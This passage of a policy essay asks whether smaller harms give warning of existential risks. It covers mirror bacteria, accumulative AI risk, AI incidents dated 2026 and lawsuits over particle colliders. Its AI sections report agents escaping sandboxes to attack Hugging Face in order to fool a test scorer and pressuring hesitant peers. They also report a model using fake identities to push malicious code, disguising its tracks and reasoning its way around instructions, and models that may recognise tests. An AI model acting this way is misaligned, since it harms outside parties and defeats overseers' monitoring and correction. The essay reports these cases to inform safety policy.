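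Some people who are much more worried about extinction also count on warnings. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* supports a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe, and says an AI system might do something frightening enough to make governments act before it is too late. The AI incidents of 2026 have begun to test whether governments will respond that way.

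### Why regulators did not need a larger limit

For most of the history of safety regulation, a rule against endangering everyone would have applied to nobody outside government. An accident that killed everyone would have to be nearly three million times as deadly as the Bhopal gas leak. A private person who wanted to cause such a disaster would have had to invent a method, test it in secret, avoid arrest and spread the weapon around the world.

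Leaving extinction out of regulators' mandates was therefore sensible, because studying impossible accidents would have left inspectors less time for possible ones. But this part of the argument depends entirely on what people and companies are able to do, which can change faster than the law does.

People who disagree about AI disagree partly about whether this has changed. The journalist Derek Thompson summarises Narayanan and Kapoor as saying that new technologies have normally gone through a period of "safety chaos" before regulation caught up. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* reports that Thompson himself expects AI to become dangerous in many fields quickly, and thinks this justifies restrictions on what companies can release. The essay instead recommends making society more resilient. Resilience is a good response to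 most accidents, including many that no regulator foresees, but it works only if enough of society survives to recover.

### A hazard that spreads by itself

Mirror bacteria are a hypothetical case in which the first accident could be an existential catastrophe. Many molecules have a chemically identical mirror image that cannot be laid exactly over the original, just as a left hand cannot be laid exactly over a right hand. Cara (2026) explains in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* that many scientists expect to be able to make mirror versions of life's building blocks and eventually whole mirror organisms. In a mirror bacterium, all such molecules would be reversed.

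In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, published a warning in the journal *Science* against building mirror bacteria. Some of them had spent years working towards the technology. Two of the 38 later wrote in Think Global Health that mirror bacteria could be possible within 10 to 30 years and might resist many human immune defences. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, and may not recognise the reversed molecules of mirror bacteria. The National Academies' workshop record, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), lists humans, animals and plants among the possible victims.

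A mirror bacterium in the wild would find relatively little food it could use. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* explains that this shortage might not be enough to stop it, because it might have no natural predators and someone could engineer it to digest more of the nutrients that ordinary life produces.

With most industrial hazards, a smaller leak does less harm. A thousandth of the poison gas kills far fewer people, because the gas thins out as it spreads. But a bacterium that can grow outside the laboratory multiplies. Ten doublings turn one cell into 1,024, so a leak a thousand times smaller only delays the same outcome by about ten doublings, or ten days if the population doubles once a day. A regulator therefore could not rely on small leaks of such a bacterium to reveal the danger of large ones.

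The work leading up to a mirror bacterium might not injure anyone either. In March 2026, the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that laboratories had already built several of the basic parts, including enzymes that copy mirrored genetic material, according to BBC Science Focus. An enzyme cannot reproduce by itself, so researchers could make steady progress for years without an accident that would alarm a regulator. The board also thought that further progress could cut the cost and allow a wider range of people to try to make a mirror bacterium.

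The first mirror bacterium might be feeble and starve outside its dish, or it might infect one laboratory worker and go no further. Either outcome would be a useful warning. The argument that limits on small harms also stop large ones depends on something like this happening first, but nobody could safely release the organism to find out whether it would.

Institutions have begun to respond to mirror life before any accident. In February 2026 the World Health Organization explained why it could plausibly cause catastrophic harm, although no self-replicating mirror organism exists. ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026) describes the advice as continuing to study useful mirror molecules but drawing clear red lines around organisms that can copy themselves. It also reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium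 on making mirror cells, and that two charitable funders have said they will not pay for such work. In November, Glickstein's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), published by the research organisation RAND, still described mirror life as hypothetical and kept to the estimate of 10 to 30 years.

None of this is a legal ban. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that no government had passed a law against mirror-life research by September, and that scientists were divided on the matter. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders, then regulating the key enabling technologies later. The technology is probably at least a decade away, so there may be time to take these steps in that order. The scientists behind the 2024 warning do not believe that anyone is now trying to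 build mirror bacteria, so this is an unusually good time to ask for commitments. But voluntary commitments bind only those who make them, and one laboratory that refused could be enough to cause a disaster.

### Harm that builds up through small disruptions

Small harms can also fail as warnings because the danger can come from their accumulation. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two hypotheses. On the decisive hypothesis, an AI system far beyond human ability causes a sudden event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. On the accumulative hypothesis, many less severe disruptions gradually weaken the systems on which societies depend, until a further shock, which could be quite modest, causes a collapse from which they cannot recover.

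The disruptions Kasirzadeh has in mind include manipulation, false information, cyberattacks, leaks of personal data, discrimination, mass surveillance and the loss of jobs to automation. Researchers usually discuss these as ethical or social problems, and people concerned about extinction often treat them as a separate and less serious subject. Kasirzadeh thinks they can interact, so that each makes the others harder to withstand.

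An invented example shows how a safety limit could miss this. A country hit by a large cyberattack on its power grid can avoid collapse if it still has any one of three things: a working financial system, a competent government or a public that believes official instructions. If each fails independently in 1 out of 100 such attacks, all three fail together in 1 out of a million. Years of fraud, propaganda and dependence on unreliable software then raise each failure rate to 1 in 10, so all three fail together in 1 out of 1,000 attacks. The chance of collapse has risen a thousandfold, even though these disruptions may not have killed anyone. If all three also came to depend on the same AI service, their failures would no longer be independent and the chance would be even higher.

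Limits on individual and societal risk count deaths from particular activities and accidents, so they would miss the change entirely. *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, by Liu, Lauta and Maas, similarly criticises research on existential risk for concentrating on sudden catastrophes that could kill everyone at once.

The disruptions could also weaken people's ability to respond to warnings. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) identifies this as perhaps the most consequential AI safety failure, in which institutions gradually lose the means people use to detect, dispute and correct errors. In the formula for warning events, *r* would fall while the number of small accidents rose. The paper recommends that safety reviews assess whether an AI system improves or degrades an institution's ability to correct its mistakes. An existing regulator could add this check without first estimating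 the chance of a collapse.

The accumulative hypothesis is much less certain than the mathematics of the example. Kasirzadeh leaves others to work out how to set the critical thresholds, so a regulator cannot tell how close a society is to collapse. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor share the concern about many of the same harms but consider them unlikely to be existential. They compare them with the upheavals of the Industrial Revolution, which were severe but which societies survived. The least certain part of the hypothesis is that a collapse would be permanent, since people have often rebuilt after wars, plagues and the fall of governments.

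Stronger rules against small harms would help here, though they might do nothing about a mirror bacterium. If Kasirzadeh is right, privacy and financial regulators already help prevent an existential catastrophe. But each regulator judges the disruptions in its own field one at a time, and may reasonably decide that each is tolerable.

### Harm that no single company causes

A limit on each company's risk works when a regulator can determine how much risk each company adds. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley and co-author of *ARCHES*, thinks the most likely source of existential risk from AI does not divide up by company. His concern in the Future of Life Institute interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020) is externalities, meaning harms that fall on people outside a transaction. Many AI systems and their owners would compete with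 one another, and no company would have a commercial reason to prevent the combined damage.

Critch distinguishes existential safety from ordinary safety, which usually means preventing acute harm that happens at a particular time and place, such as a car crash. Manufacturers have a strong incentive to prevent crashes, because customers will not buy a car that crashes. But many of the ways to destroy the world would take years and involve large numbers of people and organisations. Critch compares preventing them to ethics, meaning principles that let many parties work together without ruining things for each other.

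The total risk from a group of companies can be enormous even when each company adds nothing to it. Suppose twenty companies have AI systems that take over decisions about food supply, energy and credit, and each system works as its customers want. Suppose also that the combined effect becomes disastrous once any fifteen of the companies have gone ahead, and that all twenty do. An inspector who examined any one of the companies would correctly find that it made no difference, because the other nineteen would cause the disaster without it.

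Liability has the same problem, because each defendant could show that the harm would have happened anyway. A regulator with authority over all twenty developers could limit the total and divide it among them, but a regulator that approves products one by one could not.

Researchers may also have been slow to report harms of this kind. Critch said in 2020 that medical researchers were used to discussing what could go wrong, while computer scientists had long won public funding by describing only the benefits of their work. That was starting to change, and a leading AI conference had begun to require statements about negative effects. Critch urged people worried about extinction not to dismiss colleagues who worked on discrimination or other present harms, since both groups were trying to get the field to discuss bad outcomes.

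Narayanan and Kapoor, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, are less worried about competition, at least between countries. They argue that a country that fails to regulate AI use will mostly hurt itself, so its government has a reason to act. This is convincing for a faulty medical system in one country's hospitals, but less so for systems that trade with one another across borders, because much of the harm may fall on people whom the responsible government does not represent.

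### An activity that no regulator covers

All the limits discussed so far require a regulator with authority over the activity. Privately funded biology in the United States largely lacks one. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that no overarching federal law with enforceable penalties governs laboratory safety and security. The partial exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls the possession, use and transfer of certain biological agents and toxins. Outside that programme, federal policy and guidance generally do not cover privately funded research.

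The United States Government (2026) adopted a policy on the riskiest biological research on 20 July. It declares that some research "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance", but it works by prohibiting federal funding. 虎嗅网 reports that the funding ban includes mirror life. It also reports penalties that are serious for a university: researchers who break the rules can lose their federal money and go without new life-science grants for five years.

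A company with a wealthy backer could ignore them, because it would have no federal grant to lose. Suppose such a company set out to build a mirror bacterium. The select-agent rules apply to particular agents and toxins, and might not cover a new organism until officials added it. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the new American screening policy covers only researchers with federal grants, so even the company's DNA suppliers might have no federal duty to check the order. Workplace safety law would still apply, but it is meant to protect the company's staff rather than the public. A limit of 1 in a million on individual risk would make no difference, because no official would be responsible for making the company meet it. Opponents of particle colliders have tried the courts instead.

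Congress could close much of this gap. The White House plans to seek legislation on privately funded research, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that a draft law that would extend DNA screening to everyone already exists.

Writing such a law well would be harder. The July policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) describes experts' fears that limits on carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, told reporters that the policy could be too loose or too strict. Officials had already suspended 40 projects in 2025 because they might involve dangerous research, and about half concerned tuberculosis, a treatable disease that spreads slowly.

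## Whether smaller AI harms have triggered regulation

In 2026 AI systems attacked outside organisations and individuals while companies, and in one case a government institute, were testing them. Nobody is known to have been injured. The attacks roughly fit the smaller-harm argument, because they gave warning while there was still time to act. But the argument also depends on someone with the power to act doing so.

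### Which existing regulators reach AI

Sector regulators regulate AI as part of the product or service that contains it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that its maker intends for diagnosing or treating disease. The road-safety regulator can order a recall of cars with faulty driving software, and electricity regulators set cybersecurity standards for the companies that run the grid. These powers depend on what a model is for or who is using it. The FDA generally does not review a chatbot unless its developer sells it for medical purposes, even if many doctors consult it. The grid standards apply to power companies but not to the developer of a model that breaks into a power company's systems.

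Consumer protection law reaches further, because it covers deceptive or unfair conduct by almost any business. On 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The grounds include deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). The state accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings and marketing ChatGPT to children while hiding its risks (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). By November at least eight states were suing over the chatbot (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). They allege, among other things, that it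 gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to kill themselves or others.

AI harms lead to legal action once they reach customers, and these cases may well make chatbots safer. But a developer can create a dangerous model long before it sells anything. During training, there is no customer to mislead. The company may then use the model internally for months, to write code or run experiments, with no patient or passenger for a sector regulator to protect. When the company releases the model for general use, no sector regulator is responsible for reviewing it as a whole, because it has no particular intended use.

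### The break-in at Hugging Face

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. They worked as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps, inside isolated virtual computers called sandboxes. Many of these sandboxes were supposed to keep agents from reaching the internet or one another.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left a note on 12 May to ask other agents for a missing file, using a service the sandboxes relied on to install software. The service became a message board, and by 26 May an agent had also used it to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who later needed to know did not understand what it meant. When heavy use by agents crashed the service on 4 July, security staff removed exposed passwords and rebuilt it, which happened to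 wipe the message board. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software. About 1,200 of them used their shared board, and 93% of the tasks that came up there were among the 198, out of 898, that OpenAI's models had never solved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, drew on six days of work at OpenAI's premises. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, reports that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours. About 700 of the agents on the board joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to learn how to fool the test's automatic scorer. They believed that the scorer would reject an answer if it detected cheating.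 OpenAI found that the version it was using did not check for cheating, so the attack did not improve their scores.

On 11 July the agents used previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, and a day later they had the equivalent of administrator access to several groups of machines. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data, but others dropped their objections under pressure. One agent paused because it thought the attack was unauthorised, then carried on after another agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline.

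When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible, which Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists among the main findings. OpenAI stopped the tests after a security alert on 19 July, by which time the agents had administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI connected the agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

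Until then, only the two companies could intervene. OpenAI could have shut down the tests at any time, and Hugging Face could have locked the intruders out. No American regulator had to approve the training or the tests, and none was responsible for monitoring them. The voluntary federal checks before release would not have helped either, because OpenAI never meant to release this model.

OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on the ExploitGym tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight.

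The outside investigators could not settle such questions. Greenblatt explains that their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour, almost all of it between 7 and 13 July, but not the company's safeguards or its plans for fixing them. The investigators took no payment and saw about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, far more than outsiders usually get. But OpenAI itself chose the dates, which excluded both the signs it missed in May and the later intrusion into its own cluster.

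### What California did about it

Most of the public authorities that responded were state attorneys general. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes how 15 states jointly asked OpenAI to account for the breach. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went further. He announced an investigation in September, issued a subpoena at the end of that month and sued on 16 November, almost four months after OpenAI's disclosure.

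The suit uses two state laws much older than frontier AI. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) identifies them as the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights a community shares. Florida's case is about a product on sale, but California also objects to how OpenAI built and tested its models. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. If a court agrees, general state law will cover some of what developers do before they release a model.

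*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. If that is true, regulators and rival developers did not know about most of these incidents until a state with subpoena powers asked.

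OpenAI replied, in a statement quoted by Boone, that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has found. It also pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. Its complaint is reasonable, but it is a better argument for a regulator that covers every laboratory than for taking no action.

The money at stake may not deter anyone. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. A court could count violations differently, and California also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged practices, which could cost it far more. An order to change those practices would matter most, but a judge would have to decide what counts as safe testing, and the order would bind only OpenAI.

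Congress has not yet passed a law in response, but it is too early to call this a failure. Governments took 21 months after the *Titanic* sank to agree on lifeboats for everyone, and OpenAI's disclosure was less than five months ago. The comparison is imperfect because lifeboats were already a mature technology in 1912, and ships did not become much more dangerous during the negotiations.

### A government test that reached strangers

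The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. In late July 2026 it gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge in which they had to find protected data in a simulated network. To measure what the models could really do, it left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. UK AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

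In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It used several fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and its staff terminated every run within an hour. They found no resulting harm, but concluded that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people being alert.

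The instructions partly explain the agents' misbehavior. In some runs, an error in them made the challenge seem impossible to solve within its limits, and nobody had told the agents to leave strangers alone. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

AISI then examined the model's alignment, which UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits. During the incident, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. To find out whether this was an honest mistake, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet connection (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, adding up to 16 pieces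 of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

With all 16 edits, the model still attacked in every sample. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Yet when they asked it directly about the same situation, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. The researchers think the model was using a kind of motivated reasoning, because its bad arguments always supported the conclusion that let it finish the task. For example, it often inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer must be an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants.

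A regulator that relied on interviewing a model would therefore have learned little about how it would behave. Software that reads a model's reasoning could miss the problem too, if the reasoning presents an attack as a legitimate part of an exercise.

AISI could stop its own tests, and GitHub, which hosts the software project, helped to remove what the agent left behind. As Järviniemi and colleagues note, AISI is a research organisation within a government department. It is not a safety regulator, so it responded by investigating, publishing its findings and changing its own procedures. Its testers must now justify giving a model internet access, and it is adding monitoring that can block an agent during a test. Anthropic shared findings with AISI and published a separate analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which confirms that Mythos 5 took unauthorised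 actions in nine of its 43 runs.

### Warnings that surfaced months later

A warning event helps only if someone notices it. Anthropic searched about 141,000 old test transcripts and found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. The search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which was discovered only in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an evaluation partner had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

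Meta has disclosed a similar case, in which a model exploited a weakness at another company after a testing error gave it internet access. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents had different causes but one failure in common: "they weren't being monitored". In an earlier UK AISI test, which an error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. An alarm went off that time, and no damage followed.

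Small accidents therefore seem plentiful. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions dozens more that METR has documented across all the major AI companies. But having many accidents does not make up for weak responses to them. If 100 incidents happen for every catastrophe, and each has a 1% chance of leading people to remove the hazard, the formula for warning events gives a 50% chance that the catastrophe comes first. METR wants companies to log every incident and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations. This would raise the 1% chance and be little burden to anyone with nothing to hide.

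### When companies stop themselves

The strongest responses so far have come from the companies. After the break-in, OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible and paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI also adopted a rule that staff should respond to a severe alarm by pausing the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

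A month later, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The reported problems included deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

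On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

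These decisions are good evidence that companies can show restraint despite commercial pressure. OpenAI gave up a release and accepted what it called significant costs and delays to its research. Anthropic's delay also covers training, which sector regulators do not cover. But each company chose its own standard, judged whether it had met that standard and could restart whenever it liked. None of the decisions bound a competitor, which helps to explain why a six-week delay at one leading company might give the world only a few extra days.

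### When a model recognises the test

OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra because its tests had revealed a fault. Such tests are less likely to reveal faults if a model can tell it is being tested and behaves better as a result.

Järviniemi and colleagues had this difficulty when they tried to find out how common the July behaviour was. They tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the task. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Three newer Anthropic models did so in 1% of runs or fewer, and one of them, Opus 5.5, never did.

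Some of this apparently rapid progress may be real, but the newer Anthropic models' outputs also raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often. This happened in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs. The researchers say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment, because the models may instead have become better at detecting tests.

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it detects a test, but misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. If it detects 98 out of 100 tests, testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.2% of runs, a fiftieth of the true rate, and a regulator with a 1% limit would approve the model.

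A test can also overstate the danger, because a model that treats everything around it as fake may do things it would not do to real people. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, which makes its 32% hard to interpret. The researchers still advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence when a model has called its surroundings simulated. In July, Mythos 5 called a real person simulated.

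### The case for relying on existing regulators

Supporters of relying on existing law could point out that ordinary precautions worked well. A maintainer rejected the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. The attack on Hugging Face exposed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua, but the company found no effect on other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. UK AISI still considers standard cybersecurity the most effective response. Such defences also work against human criminals and against models from countries outside a domestic regulator's authority.

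Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a broader reason to invest in defences. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, and they want institutions to reform. If they are right about the pace, regulators of hospitals, banks and power grids should have time to learn, since each will see AI's effects as its own industry adopts it. Those regulators also know far more about their industries than a new AI agency would.

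This is a good plan for risks that come from adopting AI, but it does less about risks that arise before anyone outside the developer has adopted it. Based on its own incident, AISI warned that capable agents in internal research settings may cause harm by going beyond what anyone authorised. More staff at the FDA or the banking regulators would not have changed what happened in July, because the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face had no patients, depositors or other customers.

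## What courts and criminal law can do about a risk to everyone

People who think an activity endangers everyone can ask a court to stop it, even if no regulator covers it. Opponents of two particle colliders tried this between 1999 and 2010 but never persuaded a judge to halt an experiment. The colliders were almost certainly safe, but the cases show that the law had not clearly settled who should decide whether the remaining risk was small enough, or what standard they should use.

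### The strange-matter scare at Brookhaven

In 2000 the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at the US Department of Energy's Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, began smashing gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. According to Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, the scare about the machine began after *Scientific American* published an article about it in 1999 and alarmed readers wrote in about black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek, who later won a Nobel Prize, replied that RHIC could not make them, but raised the possibility that the collisions might produce strangelets, tiny lumps of a hypothetical substance called strange matter.

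People feared that a strangelet would convert the ordinary matter it touched into more strange matter. It might grow inside the Earth for years or decades, until the whole planet had become a ball about 100 metres across. Wilczek called this "not plausible", but the press reported it.

The laboratory's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to report on the danger. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* found no reason to delay the experiments. One of them, Robert Jaffe, told a student newspaper that the director had to take an "absurd safety question" seriously to protect the laboratory's reputation. The American judge Richard Posner later pointed out that all four either planned to take part in RHIC's experiments or wanted the results for their own theoretical work.

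As part of the review, the panel used the Moon's survival to calculate an upper bound on the risk. Cosmic rays, some of which are heavy nuclei, have been hitting the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. If the Moon has survived 10,000 times as many comparable collisions as RHIC would ever produce, the chance that RHIC would cause a disaster is probably no more than about 1 in 10,000. One of the panel's more cautious calculations implied roughly that figure for RHIC's planned ten years, and the panel said this left "a comfortable margin of error".

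In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent wrote that "no sane person would seek to reassure the public" with such a number, and suspected that the panel had been confused. After he complained, the panel refined its calculation and lowered the bound to 1 in 100,000. It also deleted the word "comfortable" and declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable. With six billion people then alive, even the new bound allowed for up to 60,000 expected deaths.

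Kent stressed that these figures are upper bounds on the risk, not estimates of it. The true risk could be anywhere from zero to the bound, so a weak bound indicates a lack of evidence rather than a danger. But a laboratory that cites the bound as a reason to proceed has to defend the number.

A second group of physicists, connected with the European laboratory CERN, made a different mistake. They used the rate at which astronomers see stars explode to calculate an upper bound on the risk of about 1 in 500 million a year, and concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". If the yearly risk were that high, a disaster would be more likely than not over that period. Both groups knew far more physics than any regulator, but both made mistakes in judging what the risk meant for the public.

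Kent wanted society to agree on acceptable risk limits before anyone proposed a particular experiment, and wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to join the debate. He calculated that a limit consistent with existing policy on radiation would be about 1 in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵) a year, even without counting future generations. That is a billion times stricter than the panel's revised bound. No study of the Moon could show that an experiment met such a limit, so the case for safety would have to rest on theory.

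No outside body had to approve any of this. The 1974 split that created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission left the government's nuclear research side, which later became part of the Department of Energy, to regulate itself. In the 1990s a task force at the commission recommended ending this arrangement, but the effort stalled. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never sought fresh authorisation after the panel revised its figures. By 2016 the programme, planned to last ten years, was in its fifteenth and had moved on to copper and uranium nuclei, and Johnson found no new safety assessment.

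### Why physicists were confident anyway

The panel relied mainly on theory rather than on the Moon. Theory counted against each of the three conditions for a disaster: strange matter would have to be stable, strangelets would have to carry a negative charge, and RHIC would have to be able to make them. A positive strangelet would repel ordinary nuclei, which are also positive, instead of absorbing them.

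The argument from cosmic rays has gaps. Most of the heavy nuclei that hit the Moon are iron, which is much lighter than gold, so the Moon's survival would prove little if only gold collisions were dangerous. Strangelets made in space might decay before they reached a star, while those made on Earth would already be surrounded by matter. But Kent (2000) accepted in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that these gaps did not affect the theoretical arguments.

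CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, reaches much higher energies. CERN's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) concluded that it was less likely to make strangelets than earlier, weaker machines, because its collisions are too hot for a fragile lump of matter to form easily. The other main fear was a microscopic black hole, but most physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate at once. Cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions, and if these made dangerous black holes that did not evaporate, the black holes should have destroyed very dense stars that still exist.

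### How the lawsuits ended

Walter Wagner, one of the readers who had written to *Scientific American*, sued over RHIC in San Francisco in 1999 and in New York in 2000. The judge dismissed the New York case because it was too similar to the first. In 2008 Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii to stop the LHC. They relied on a law that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions.

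In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), the judge in the District of Hawaii did not rule on whether the LHC was safe. The United States had paid $531 million towards the LHC, less than 10% of the construction cost, and had no vote on CERN's council, so the judge decided that the project was not a major federal action and that the court had no jurisdiction. The Ninth Circuit's appeal judges gave different reasons in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010). They held that a person needs a credible threat of harm to sue in a federal court, and that "speculative fear of future harm" is not enough. They added that an order against the US government would not have stopped CERN.

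European courts were no more receptive. Arvidsson's (2023) doctoral thesis on the LHC dispute, *Safeguarding the Far Future*, reports that a Swiss court dismissed one case because a treaty gives CERN immunity from lawsuits in Switzerland. Tan reports that a group led by the German chemist Otto Rössler applied to the European Court of Human Rights. Arvidsson found no court that had ruled on whether the LHC was safe.

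Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG 2010) set out a standard for when the state must act against such a risk. A German woman living in Zurich wanted her government to make CERN keep the LHC's energy down to levels that older machines had used. The court reasoned that the greater the possible harm, the less probable it needs to be before the state must act. If a scientific project might have apocalyptic results, that outcome must be practically ruled out, judged by current science and technology. If experts cannot rule it out and can explain how it might happen, the state must take precautions and must not take part in the project.

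The woman still lost her case. According to The Local, the judges found that she could not explain coherently how the disaster would happen. They thought a government may rely on well-tested science and need not disprove every theory before allowing an experiment, since otherwise there could be no large experiments. They also left it to the government to weigh scientific opinion, with courts checking only that it had done so properly.

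This is a better standard than the American courts offered, because it specifies what a government must show. It suited the LHC case, where even the dissenters claimed only that nobody had disproved their theory. A case about advanced AI would be harder to dismiss on the same grounds, since many leading researchers think a catastrophe is possible and can describe how it might happen.

### Why American courts could not review the decision

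Johnson examined each legal route an American might have used to challenge RHIC and found them all blocked or uncertain. The first obstacle is sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue the federal government without its consent. Congress has consented in several statutes, but none fits a challenge to a dangerous experiment.

The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue over injuries that federal employees cause through negligence. It offers only money after the harm is done, so it cannot stop an experiment. Its discretionary-function exception protects decisions that involve a policy judgment, and courts have read the exception very broadly. In one case, a laboratory employee used a winch to pull at a wrecked car while a police bomb technician was leaning into it, and the car struck her head. The court held that the decision to use a winch was protected. A decision to run a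 particle collider would almost certainly be protected too.

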